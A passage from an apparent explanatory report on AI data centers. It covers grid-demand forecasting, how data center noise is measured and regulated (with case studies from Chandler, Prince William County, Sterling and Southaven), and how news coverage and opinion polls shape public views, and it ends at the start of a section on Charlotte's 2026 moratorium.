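If a utility builds for every request, its other customers may pay for lines and substations that nobody uses, unless contracts put that cost on the developers. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, has a 70 GW queue, and Google estimated in testimony that connecting all of it would take about 233 substations, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. Contracts like AEP Ohio's reduce the risk, but they last at most 12 years, while a transmission line lasts for decades. Oncor has been cautious despite the size of its queue. Its $47.5 billion capital plan includes no spending for Batch Zero and won't until at least 2027.

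Discounting forecasts too heavily can leave a region short of power, because power plants and lines often take longer to build than data centers. PJM's auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. It attracted only 525 MW of new or upgraded generation, even though the price reached its cap for the third year running. If PJM waits to see which of the projected data centers open, any plant started after that will be finished years late.

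An unreliable forecast also delays grid planning. Courtney Hjaltman, a Texas utility commissioner, called ERCOT's long-term forecast "the backbone of so much of what we do here", The Texas Tribune reported. In 2026 the commission let ERCOT skip both its May report on whether supply would meet demand and that year's regional transmission plan because the forecast was in dispute.

If a hundred data centers each request 100 MW on an officer letter, a planner who accepts the requests in full prepares for 10,000 MW, while one who applies the Texas discounts prepares for about 2,800 MW. If every site opens and draws 75 MW, the planner who used the discounts is 4,700 MW short. If the older pattern holds, the planner who accepted the requests in full has prepared for over 7,000 MW too much. Vegas and colleagues said ERCOT could update its percentages as new sites switch on. Until it does, Texas is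 basing its discounts for AI campuses on data centers that were due to open between 2022 and 2024, many of which developers planned before the AI boom.

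## Noise: complaints, measurements and limits

No one meters a data center's noise the way utilities meter its water and electricity. Published noise figures mostly come from residents' sound meters, officials' spot checks and consultants' models. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, searched the record up to July 2026 and found no peer-reviewed measurement study of a named hyperscale site in the United States. The best survey they found was one that Microsoft had to commission for a data center near Sydney as a condition of planning consent.

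### Where the sound comes from

Fans make much of the continuous noise. They push air through chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers, and each passing blade makes a pulse of sound. A six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute makes 118 pulses a second, which produces a tone of 118 hertz (Hz), a little more than an octave below middle C. Consultants traced a hum at the Atlas Power site near Williston, North Dakota, to a fan of this kind from broadcast audio alone. Transformers add a hum at 120 Hz and multiples of it.

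Backup generators are louder but run mainly for tests and power cuts. Residents of West Jordan, Utah, complained about both the hum and the generators, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘I literally just leave my house’* (2026). At its campus of eight data centers in Chandler, Arizona, CyrusOne does routine generator runs on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., though its *Back-up Generator Schedule* also lists a 12-hour session in August 2026. Some sites run their own gas turbines around the clock, so their noise is closer to a power plant's.

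The cooling system probably has the largest effect on how loud a site is. EESI, an environmental policy institute, reports that sites without water cooling tend to be noisier, so a town that pushes a developer toward dry cooling to save water may get more noise. But evaporative towers have big fans too. Bray and Dominici estimate that the loudest air-cooled equipment is 15 to 30 decibels louder than designs that mostly do without fans. They based that estimate on equipment data, and nobody has compared working sites that differ only in their cooling.

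### Reading a decibel figure

The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Two equal sources have twice the energy of one, which adds 3 dB, so two 50 dB fans together make 53 dB, not 100. Sound from a small source in the open spreads over four times the area each time the distance doubles, so the level falls by about 6 dB. A machine that measures 70 dB at 50 meters should measure 64 dB at 100 meters and 52 dB at 400.

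Large equipment doesn't follow that rule close up. At the Sydney site, an enclosed generator measured 75 to 77 dB at 1 meter. By the rule, the level would be about 50 dB at 20 meters and 40 dB at 60, but the consultants measured 52 to 58 dB over that range. The rule applies to sound from a single point, and a large generator doesn't behave like one when measured from 1 meter away. Other noise probably also added to the more distant readings.

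People hear quiet, low-pitched sounds poorly, so most ordinances use dBA, a scale that heavily discounts low frequencies. The dBC scale hardly discounts them. At 63 Hz, dBA subtracts 26 dB and dBC subtracts less than 1, so a 70 dB hum reads about 44 dBA but 69 dBC.

| A 70 dB tone at | reads in dBA | reads in dBC |
|---|---|---|
| 31.5 Hz | 31 | 67 |
| 63 Hz | 44 | 69 |
| 125 Hz | 54 | 70 |
| 1,000 Hz | 70 | 70 |

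Under a German standard, a gap of about 20 dB between the dBC and dBA readings is a warning that dBA alone can't describe the sound. The 63 Hz hum has a gap of 25 dB. But dBC matches people's response to quiet and moderate sounds less well than dBA does, according to Acentech, an acoustics consultancy. Nearly all the research linking noise to health also uses dBA, so Bray and Dominici want both scales used.

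### Why a site can comply while its neighbors lie awake

Many noise limits apply to an average. Suppose a generator test produces 70 dBA at a property line for one hour, and the level there is 45 dBA for the other 14 hours between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The daytime average is 58 dBA, which meets a 60 dBA limit. The same test would exceed a 60 dBA limit on the highest reading. The data center rules in Rush County, Indiana (2026), are worded as a maximum, 60 dBA by day and 45 dBA at night.

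A steady hum has no quiet hours to bring the average down. Prince William County, in northern Virginia, long had a night limit of 55 dBA. Its acoustics consultant, Nelson Acoustics, calculated in *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025) that a constant 55 dBA would measure 62 on the day-night scale, which adds 10 dB to sound at night because people are more sensitive then. Engineers consider anything above 55 on that scale incompatible with suburban homes. Moderate low-frequency noise would raise the equivalent level to 65, at which the firm expected 40 percent of suburban residents to be highly annoyed while the noise was new and 25 percent in the long run. The firm reached those percentages by extending methods that have worked best for transportation noise.

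Inspectors also have to separate the site's noise from background noise. Nelson Acoustics' method subtracts the background level from the total, which works only if the two differ by at least 3 dB. If traffic alone measures 50 dBA and traffic plus the data center measures 52, the site is contributing about 48 dBA. The gap is too small for the county to prove that, though a neighbor may still hear the hum through the traffic.

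Where noise is measured can also favor the data center. At the Tanner Way data centers in Prince William, which have 424 exhaust fans, consultants found that the sound was most distinct farther into the neighborhood, according to slides from Prince William County (2025). Walls around the roof probably shield the nearest houses. Ordinances generally regulate outdoor levels, not the levels in the bedrooms where people sleep. A wood-frame house with its windows slightly open reduces sound by 25 dB at 1,000 Hz but only 15 dB at 63 Hz, so the sound that gets in is mostly low-frequency rumble.

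A data center's noise can vary with the weather. Residents near a Loudoun County, Virginia, site that cools itself with outdoor air said it was quiet above 70°F and loudest at about 50°F, according to *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024). The owner, Compass, measured the noise after complaints and found it was below the county limit.

### Readings from the best-known disputes

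The figures in this table, except for the limits, come from Bray and Dominici, who warn against comparing them directly because the distances, instruments and times differ.

| Place | Who measured | Reading | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler, Arizona | City official, reported 2023 | 45–50 dB, background near data centers | Measured background (new sites only) |
| Great Oak, Prince William County | Residents, reported 2023 | Up to 65 dBA at night | 55 dBA at night |
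| Great Oak, after quieter fans | Residents, reported 2023–25 | 48–55 dBA; 60–63 dBC | 55 dBA at night |
| Sterling, Loudoun County | County supervisor, spring 2026 | 51–53 dBA at a home's property line | 55 dBA |
| Southaven, Mississippi | Television station, January 2026 | 42–65 dBA | Not reported |
| Southaven | Mayor, reported May 2026 | 39–70 dBA | Not reported |

The first data center hum to become famous through the national press was in Chandler, Arizona. Bosker's *Why Everything Is Getting Louder* (2019), in The Atlantic, described how Karthic Thallikar began hearing a noise around his subdivision in late 2014. He later told ABC15 that the sound from the CyrusOne campus entered his bedrooms year-round.

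The documented tone lies between 630 and 1,000 Hz, which a dBA meter records almost in full. The usual explanation, that dBA misses low-frequency noise, therefore doesn't fit this case, and switching to dBC would not have helped. The more likely problem is that a steady single pitch annoys people more than sound spread across many frequencies at the same level. International standards add 3 to 6 dB to a reading for an audible tone, but many local ordinances don't. CyrusOne had to install noise-reducing equipment in 2018, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Arizona city adopts data center zoning ordinance*.

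Residents of Great Oak, a subdivision beside Amazon's Tanner Way buildings, recorded noise well above 55 dBA at night. That wasn't necessarily a violation at first, because the county exempted commercial cooling equipment at night until 2023, according to Prince William County's *Data Center Ordinance Advisory Group*. Amazon then refitted its fans, which residents estimated cost about $30 million, and the residents' readings fell by about 10 dBA. The drop is good evidence that the fans caused much of the noise, even if the meters were imprecise.

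The county's consultant measured the remaining noise with two meters in the neighborhood for most of a week that April (Nelson 2025, *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*). The dBA readings were nearly identical at both points and rose and fell with traffic. The dBC readings differed, which Nelson attributed to the data center. It appeared to add 2 to 4 dB at low frequencies, which he judged to be within the limits then under discussion. He also suggested that years of louder noise had made residents better at noticing the noise that remained.

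The strongest tone he recorded was at 90 Hz, from about 3 to 7 a.m., and he had been told it came from a commuter train yard. Two months earlier, the county's consultants had listed a 90 Hz tone among their observations of Tanner Way's noise. If the train yard is the source, officials had been attributing some of its noise to Amazon. Residents had also documented tones near 140 Hz, which the trains don't explain.

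Vantage's VA2 campus in Sterling is the clearest example of a site that complies with its noise ordinance and still disturbs people. It generates its own power with gas turbines, and in D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* one neighbor described a high-pitched whine followed by a lower sound. The supervisor's readings were 2 to 4 dB under the limit. Nelson Acoustics adds 7 dB to convert a steady level to the day-night scale, so 52 dBA becomes 59, above the suburban threshold of 55. In 2026 an emergency took the turbines offline and the campus ran its backup generators. According to Northern Virginia Magazine, the state's environmental director wrote that his agency had no authority to stop the generators.

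Southaven has the widest range of readings. Gas turbines there power Colossus, the Memphis-area computing complex owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. A class action filed in June 2026 alleges noise above 70 dBA at homes' property lines, and residents have recorded levels in the 70s. The mayor's readings span 31 dB, a factor of more than 1,000 in sound energy, so they probably come from very different distances or operating conditions. A reporter could accurately quote the lowest or the highest reading, and the two stories would give readers opposite impressions. After noise-reduction work, the mayor said xAI was complying with the city's requests, but residents disputed that.

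The same stories often mention the bitcoin mine at Granbury, Texas, but it isn't an AI data center, and its fans may sound quite different from a chiller plant. Time magazine reported in 2024 that dozens of people nearby blamed the mine for illnesses. Texas law presumes noise unreasonable only above 85 dB, far higher than any limit in the table, so complying with it doesn't show that neighbors can sleep. Bray and Dominici's list of measured sites doesn't include Granbury, and their search found no health study of the neighbors of any data center.

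### Decibel figures from inside the building

The City of Linn Valley, Kansas, responded to a viral claim that data centers produce "96 decibels, 24 hours a day". *Set Permissible Noise Levels*, an advocacy guide from the AI Now Institute, puts noise "around" data centers at up to 92 dBA and presents that figure alongside the federal threshold for hearing protection at work.

Trade accounts put noise in the aisles of air-cooled server rooms at 85 to 95 dBA. Sound from a small source drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so 92 dBA at 1 meter would be about 52 dBA at 100 meters. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of 40 to 59 dB for reported levels in nearby communities. The World Health Organization's night guideline for road traffic is 45 dB. The noise is therefore unlikely to damage neighbors' hearing, but it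 could plausibly disturb their sleep.

### What the health research supports

Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed study that compared residents' health with measured data center noise, and they call the health risk a hypothesis. Studies link road, rail and aircraft noise to annoyance, disturbed sleep and heart disease. A systematic review of low-frequency noise in general found a consistent association with annoyance and weaker evidence on sleep.

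Advocates tend to blur these categories. *What Research Says About the Public Health Dangers of Noise Pollution* (2025), a paper by Prince William's citizen panel, the Data Center Ordinance Advisory Group, relies on research about traffic noise, including at an apartment building over a Manhattan highway where the eighth floor gets around 66 dB. That is well above the levels Great Oak residents reported after the new fans were installed, so the comparison overstates their likely risk. It may also understate their annoyance, since a data center's hum is steady and tonal, unlike traffic noise.

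Erdélyi, Fuermaier and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Frequency Noise*, surveyed 190 Dutch adults who said they perceived low-frequency noise and 371 who didn't. The first group commonly reported trouble sleeping. The comparison used self-reported symptoms and no sound measurements from participants' homes, so it can't show that noise caused the symptoms.

Neighbors can honestly disagree about whether there is a hum. *Subjective Complaints and Coping Strategies of Individuals with Reported Low-Frequency Noise Perceptions* cites estimates that between 2 and 34 percent of people perceive low-frequency noise, with a pooled figure of 10.5 percent, so a reporter who interviews ten neighbors might find only one who hears it.

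### Infrasound

Infrasound is sound below 20 Hz, too low for most people to hear at ordinary levels. Some opponents of data centers blame it for nausea, dizziness and a feeling of vibration. Wind turbines are the nearest well-studied comparison. Laboratory experiments have produced those effects, but only with stronger infrasound than turbines make, according to *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound*. Research on turbines does link the sound people can hear to annoyance and self-reported sleep trouble.

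Measurements near data centers point to audible hums. Most documented tones lie between 70 and 140 Hz, and a six-blade fan would have to turn slower than 200 times a minute for its tone to drop below 20 Hz, the usual lower limit of hearing. Nelson Acoustics left the two lowest frequency bands out of its proposed limits because it had not observed significant equipment noise in them.

Rattling windows don't prove the presence of infrasound, because audible sound can also shake them. Nelson Acoustics puts the threshold for vibration that people can feel in a window at 66 dB around 25 Hz, a frequency people can hear if the sound is loud enough. Doubt remains about gas turbines because nobody has published a calibrated frequency analysis of the noise at Southaven or Sterling. Measurements down to 8 Hz could largely settle the question.

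### Ordinances that changed the scale

Prince William County's consultants proposed the most ambitious fix: separate limits for nine frequency bands, which together came to about 43 dBA at night. They forecast that 10 percent of suburban residents would be highly annoyed in the long run under those limits, compared with 25 percent under the old rule. In October 2025, the Board of County Supervisors voted 5–2 for a limit in dBC instead.

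*The thousand-dollar line* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on 73 Virginia noise rules, traces how a county's proposed noise ordinance was weakened. A staff report raised all the consultants' values by 6 dB, which allows four times the sound energy. A county executive wrote that data center representatives "understand the ordinance won't impact their business" but disliked its message. The board dissolved the citizen panel the same month, and the frequency table remains in the county code only as advice.

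Supervisor Kenny Boddye, who sponsored the final version, defends it in *Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*. He argues that band-by-band enforcement is expensive and invites lawsuits, and that the strict limits would have caught hospitals and an ice rink. The consultants' tests give him some support, because school buses and insects pushed noise above the draft limits in places with no data centers. The inspectors' method of subtracting background noise would have kept many of those places within the limits, but it would have made measurements more complicated.

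Turner calls the weakened standard the strictest in Virginia, which is doubtful. Nelson Acoustics' comparison shows that Warrenton, a town in the next county, has lower night limits than Prince William's raised limits in every frequency band Warrenton regulates. But Turner is right that most Virginia noise rules can't restrict a hum. Forty of the 73 set no numeric limit, and only eight mention tones. In 2016, Loudoun County's staff estimated that regulating tones would cost $1,000, and the county declined to do it, partly for fear of losing data centers to its neighbors. Fox 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* reports that the county now expects to finish new data center standards in spring 2027.

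Prince William County's noise rule took effect on May 1, 2026. According to the county's *Steady Tonal Noise*, staff with professional-grade meters will aim to test within 48 to 72 hours of a complaint. Operators face fines first, then misdemeanor charges if they don't fix the problem.

In April 2026, Weld County, Colorado, added a limit of 65 dBC at the property line and kept its dBA limits (Weld County, 2026). The new limit would prohibit severe rumble such as the 70 dB hum at 63 Hz, which exceeds it by 4 dB but would pass almost any dBA rule because it measures only 44 dBA. It would allow moderate rumble such as Great Oak's 60 to 63 dBC, though residents there were still pressing for stricter limits.

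### Measuring before anyone builds

The City of Chandler's *Ordinance No. 5033* (2022) has become a model for places that want a sound study first. A developer must hire an independent acoustic engineer to record the existing sound level before the first neighborhood meeting, then design the site so that its noise doesn't exceed that level. The ordinance requires another study when the building opens and one each year for five years, all at peak operation. It doesn't cover existing data centers, including the CyrusOne campus that had drawn the complaints.

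The *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2024), by the county's planning consultants, JMT, describes Chandler's rule as forbidding any addition to a level of 44 decibels. Chandler's ordinance contains no such number, and it lets a data center emit as much noise as the existing level, which raises the total by 3 dB. If the next developer measures a new baseline, the permitted level rises too. JMT showed how three such buildings could take a neighborhood from 40 dBA to 49. Fixing the baseline at the first reading would keep the permitted level from rising.

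The engineering consultancy Ramboll considers noise limits based on earlier background levels untested in practice. Other places require a noise study but don't base the limit on it. The zoning text of the Town of Gilbert, next to Chandler, requires a study showing compliance with the noise rules. Fairfax County, Virginia, has required studies before and after construction since 2024, according to the Gazette Leader's *Despite dissent in ranks, Fairfax data-center update wins passage*.

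Residents have sued where noise ordinances haven't helped them. Freedman (2026) reported in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* that neighbors of a Microsoft data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, allege that its hard-to-measure hum is a nuisance and lowers their property values. *The Hum Next Door*, a review by the property broker Kidder Mathews, counts noise class actions in six states in roughly a year, at least one of which has survived a motion to dismiss.

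Measuring the existing sound level before construction would help both sides in such a case. Turner writes that no Virginia locality requires this and estimates that it costs a few thousand dollars. Prince William's consultants estimated $30,000 for a residential community. Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the cost of a data center, and a developer whose site is quiet would have evidence to show it.

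## What news coverage says and what the public believes

Only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a June 2026 survey by the consulting firm Milltown Partners that Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Most opponents therefore know about data centers' water use, power use and noise from news stories, social media and other people.

### How much coverage there is, and how accurate

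Masanet searched Nexis Uni, a news database, for English-language items that mention data centers and water use. He found about 8,000 for 2021, more than 24,000 for 2025 and more than 50,000 for the first half of 2026, about four times the 2025 pace.

The search matched any document that contained a spelling of "data center", the word "water" and one of "use", "usage", "consumption" or "withdrawal". An investor newsletter that discussed a server company on one page and a mine's water use on another would count. Press releases would count too, and a wire story might count again for each outlet that carried it. Masanet didn't check whether the hits were relevant or whether the database had changed its mix of sources. He offers the counts as a rough guide to growth, and a fourfold jump in a year is probably too large to be explained by changes in indexing.

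Two companies have measured the tone of coverage. The public relations firm INK Communications reports in its *Data Centers Special Report* (2026) that local coverage grew 186 percent in a year and that the negative share of all coverage rose by more than 10 percentage points. In 2025 it had put that share at 10 to 20 percent. The firm doesn't explain how it decides that a story is negative. In *A $64 billion blind spot*, the software company PVcase rated 29 percent of 254,148 quotes from the media as negative, and 87 percent of the quotes about noise. Mississippi was the most positive state, at 78 percent positive, although residents of Southaven live beside xAI's gas turbines.

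A negative story can be accurate, and neither company checked any figures. Nobody appears to have published an audit comparing the numbers in a random sample of data center stories with utility records. Critics such as Masley pick claims that look wrong, so their fact checks show how errors happen but not how often.

Without an audit, it is also hard to say whether the errors are mostly too high or too low. Oregon Public Broadcasting's first figure for the rise in water rates in The Dalles was far too low, and so is Google's 2021 total when a story presents it as current. *Water torture*, a blog post by bristoliver, therefore goes too far in arguing that press errors about AI's water use are always overstatements. Overstatements may well be more common, though, especially in national stories.

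### Where the figures enter the news

Local outlets obtained many of the best records, including The Oregonian's meter totals and The Roanoke Rambler's water contracts, but they also miss some, such as the footnote about QTS's unbilled water in Fayette County's committee packet. An El Paso reporter told Columbia Journalism Review that he "probably could have focused a little bit more" in his coverage of a Meta deal there nearly three years earlier. He now thinks reporters should comb the agendas of the water utility and the city council, but a town with no local reporter may have nobody to do that.

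Trade outlets such as Utility Dive read regulatory filings closely, though they make arithmetic mistakes too. National outlets reach far more people, but they often drop qualifications when they repeat one another, as they did with Bloomberg's 267 percent figure and the claim of a bottle of water per email.

Advocacy videos can cover a story before major newspapers do. More Perfect Union filmed the Morrises in Georgia two months before The New York Times wrote about them. Social media then amplifies stories already circulating. INK Communications reports that online conversation about data centers grew 157 percent in six months, three times as fast as news coverage.

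Some outlets have also taken sides in their framing. *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat*, by the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, describes the network moving from covering local worries about water and bills toward portraying opponents as a danger to the country's position in AI. AllSides' *The Wall Street Journal Has a Strong Pro-Data Center Bias* (2026) judged both the Journal's news stories and its opinion pages to be favorable to data centers. Both reviewers chose their own examples, and an outlet's numbers can be right or wrong whichever side it favors.

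### What polls find about a data center nearby

Every pollster that has repeated its question has found opposition rising, but the levels differ widely. In March 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by phone about building data centers "in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed and 23 percent somewhat opposed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports a 12-point rise since a national survey taken in almost the same weeks as Gallup's, which implies that 49 percent were opposed then.

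The table below adds five other polls. The University of Virginia (UVA) National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) used nearly the same wording as Gallup. Another is from the climate coalition America Is All In (2026). NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports a survey by Heatmap Pro, the research arm of an energy news site. The last two are Politico's *Poll* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

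| Poll | When (2026) | Who answered | Where the site would be | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | January, then October | Americans | Within three miles of home | 28%, then 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March, then later | US adults | In their area | 49%, then 61% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | In their area, for AI | 71% |
| UVA National Security Institute | June | 3,200 adults | In their local area, for AI | 65% |
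| America Is All In | Published July | Americans | In their community | 44% |
| Heatmap Pro | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | Near where they live | 75% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published November | Voters | Near them | 57% |

Poll results differ partly because some polls make it easier to give no opinion. Only about 2 percent of Gallup's respondents had no opinion, compared with 22 percent in the America Is All In poll, which found 35 percent in support. Polls also differ in whether they survey voters or all adults, and in whether they reach people by phone, online or by text message. Comparing Politico's 28 percent for January with Gallup's 71 percent for March would suggest a collapse in support that probably didn't happen. It is safer to compare each poll with its own earlier results. Heatmap Pro's figure rose 33 points in a year, and strong support in its polls fell from 13 to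 4 percent, according to TechRadar (2026).

People are more tolerant of data centers in general than of ones in their own communities. Before asking about respondents' own communities, America Is All In found 43 percent in favor of building data centers in the United States and 34 percent opposed. State polls show the same trend as the national ones. Bull Moose Project's *A Way Forward on Data Centers*, an advocacy page, cites an April Washington Post survey in which almost 60 percent of Virginians opposed construction, up from less than 25 percent three years earlier.

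News outlets can also misreport the polls. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that 56 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of independents and 39 percent of Republicans in the Gallup survey had a "not in my backyard" attitude. Those figures can't average out to the 71 percent who were opposed overall. They are almost certainly the shares who were *strongly* opposed, so the story makes opposition look much weaker than it was in every group.

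### Why people say they are opposed

The ranking of reasons depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half mentioned local resources, 22 percent quality of life, 20 percent living costs and 14 percent a general dislike of AI. When Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gave 1,000 people a list to tick, 59 percent chose higher energy or water prices and 44 percent chose job losses from AI. Many people select a worry about AI when it is listed, but few opponents raise one themselves.

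Asking people to rate each concern separately can fail to show which ones matter most to them. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, asked 2,202 registered voters in July how concerned they were about six possible effects. Higher bills, secret deals and subsidies each concerned 77 percent, and noise, the lowest, concerned 73 percent. Someone who is unhappy about data centers will probably say they are concerned about all six.

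Other poll questions include a reason in the answer choices. In Verasight's *More Americans want to limit AI data centers than welcome them* (2026), respondents could choose to limit the sites "because they use too much electricity, land, and water" or to welcome them for jobs and investment. Limits led by 53 to 25 percent, but people who wanted limits because of noise had no separate option.

These polls measure concern, and few test knowledge. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults in January. Thirty-nine percent thought data centers were bad for the environment, 4 percent thought they were good for it, and more than half gave neither answer. E&E News reported that many respondents in an early 2026 Politico poll said they knew little about data centers. None of these polls asked people to estimate how much water a data center uses, so they can't show whether the public overestimates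 the amount.

### What people write and say in public

For *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), Koyama, Chen and Saxena collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers and 102,328 comments. An AI model classified 246 posts as against data centers, 96 as in favor and 456 as neither. The opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as the favorable ones. The researchers then sorted 243 opposing posts by argument. The largest group, 42.8 percent, was about scarce water and electricity. Another 34.2 percent were about secrecy and disputed approvals, 12.8 percent were political calls for a pause, and 8.2 percent were about who profits and who pays.

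The labeling rules make those shares less certain than they look. The model had to count a post as opposition if it raised a concern about water, electricity, cost or health, or if it reported a rejected project, so a resident who asked whether a site would strain the wells would count as an opponent. The researchers also grouped the model's short explanations of the posts instead of the posts, and "electricity" was a leading word in three of the four groups. The favorable label was even less reliable. Only 12 of the 96 posts with that label were usable for finding themes, partly because some weren't favorable. The researchers note that Reddit's users don't represent the communities affected.

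The study is more informative about what draws attention. The five phrases that drew the most votes and comments on opposing posts came from three news stories: Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause, IBM's chief executive doubting that AI spending would pay off, and a Wyoming data center that would use five times as much power as the state's "human occupants". The Wyoming comparison counts homes but not businesses or industry. A favorable post claimed that Arizona data centers raise 50 times more tax per gallon of water than golf courses, but almost any business that uses little water would do well on that measure.

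People who speak at public hearings also choose to be there. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a report that rated 90 percent of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings as negative. That is 15 points above the highest poll in the table, as one would expect from people who feel strongly enough to attend. The comments are still important evidence for a council, because they are what its members hear.

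### Does information change support?

In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) tested whether context makes a large number less alarming. They had YouGov survey 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in July 2022. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would run 100,000 homes or one new aluminum smelter.

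More than 60 percent opposed a local data center, and the extra comparisons "made little difference". The researchers published no exact effect sizes. With about 750 people in each group, the survey could have missed a difference of less than about 5 points.

The experiment didn't test the effect of correcting a mistake, and every group saw figures. It also used a July total, but Microsoft's water use in Iowa appears to peak sharply in summer. Respondents who took July as typical would have greatly overestimated the company's use over the year, whether or not they saw the comparison with golf courses.

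The Rainey Center, a policy group that favors building data centers, drew the opposite conclusion in a May 2026 poll report titled *Data Centers*. It told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centers recycle water like car washes and that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to 10 years. Thirty-seven percent said this made them more supportive and 6 percent said it made them less supportive, which the center calls a 31-point shift.

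That number is much weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. There was no control group that didn't hear the statement, and respondents rated their own change of mind moments after hearing only one side. All eight of the tested arguments in favor had net scores of 24 to 37 points, including one about family photos ending up in China. Since they all scored well, the format is probably responsible for much of the effect. The statement also leaves out any water that a site evaporates outdoors.

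### Selective numbers in campaigns

In a Rainey Center poll, the most successful argument was that there had been "a lot of lies" about data centers and that new ones bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid. Some do, but the connection queues in Texas and Ohio show that many developers still want grid power. The Rainey Center also described a White House pledge as "requiring" companies to build their own power plants, then called it voluntary in a later question. In an earlier wave, it reported that 55 percent of voters had "negative or uncertain" beliefs about water use and treated this as misinformation, though being uncertain isn't the same as being misinformed.

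Industry groups also advertise directly. Virginia Connects spent at least $700,000 on digital marketing in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Tech Industry Spends Millions To Repair Data Centers' Image Problem*. One of its ads emphasized that data centers pay their own energy costs, which may be true of utility rates in Virginia but leaves out PJM's capacity auctions. The industry's promise of "dozens to hundreds" of well-paid jobs per site is accurate for some sites but leaves out subsidies, which one researcher estimated at well over a million dollars per permanent job in a study nine years earlier.

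Critics choose their numbers too, as the AI Now Institute did with its 92 decibels. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, showed people random pairs of concerns and asked which was bigger, and utility costs won 64 percent of their matchups (*AI Data Center Research Brief Deck*, 2026). A campaign could use that result to choose which worry to put in its ads, even in a state where data centers have barely affected bills.

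### Would a corrected number change minds?

If opposition comes from distrust, a lack of local benefit or dislike of AI, then an accurate water figure would do little to change it. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports an experiment by a University of Virginia institute in support of this view. The institute randomly assigned 809 adults to judge one of four facilities within 10 miles of their homes. They liked warehouses most, followed by nuclear plants, data centers and landfills. Gallup had also found that people preferred a nuclear plant to a data center, with 53 percent opposed to a nearby nuclear plant, according to *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026).

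Respondents expected a data center to bring their town less benefit than any of the other three facilities. A third of the people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, all of them favorably. Only 15 percent of those who judged a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group were skeptical. Respondents also rated data center developers as the most willing to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

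The experiment shows that people judge data centers more harshly than other large facilities, but it gives weaker evidence of why. The institute varied the type of facility but not the developer's record or the link to AI, so the evidence on distrust is only correlational. Only about 200 people judged each facility. In the institute's June survey, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

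Dislike of AI explains the starting level of opposition to data centers better than the recent rise, since opposition in the Annenberg surveys grew by 12 points while views of AI stayed stable. People may have attached an older unease about AI to data centers once projects reached their area, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution roughly told NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026). Lundry (2026), however, reviewed 145 polls in *Data Center Doldrums* and concluded that the November elections were about bills, not technology. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) gives more weight to life in the community.

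If a lack of local benefit were the main problem, payments should reduce opposition. The Virginia researchers asked people who didn't already support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent said it would take more than $1 million. Answers to a hypothetical offer are a poor guide to behavior, but the one real proposal, President Trump's "data center dividend", appears to have backfired, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026).

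Usage figures still matter despite public distrust, because some of that distrust comes from how companies and officials handled the figures, as in The Dalles and Fayetteville. Three quarters of the voters in ARI's poll wanted large data centers to disclose their electricity use. People who think developers lie may ignore a corrected figure from a developer but still believe one from the city's meter.

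No published experiment appears to test this. Such an experiment would need to show some people a utility's meter reading, others the same figure from the developer, and the rest no figure. A survey the size of Clark and Halsey's could detect a difference of about 5 points between any two of those groups.

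## Local permits, moratoria and ballot votes

A figure about a data center can enter a local decision when a resident quotes it at a hearing, city staff put it in a briefing, or a lawyer cites it in an ordinance as a reason for the law. In 2026 the council in Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a moratorium four weeks after its first briefing. The figures people quoted during those weeks had little to do with the one project the moratorium stopped.

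### Charlotte, from briefing to vote

On May 11, Charlotte city staff told the council that a data center under construction near University Place could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, about as much as 4,000 homes, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026). The site is probably PowerHouse's, which the city expects to draw 300 to 500 MW. At 300 MW, that is about 0.6 liters per kilowatt-hour, close to the yearly average for large operators, so the figure is believable and perhaps low for a hot day.

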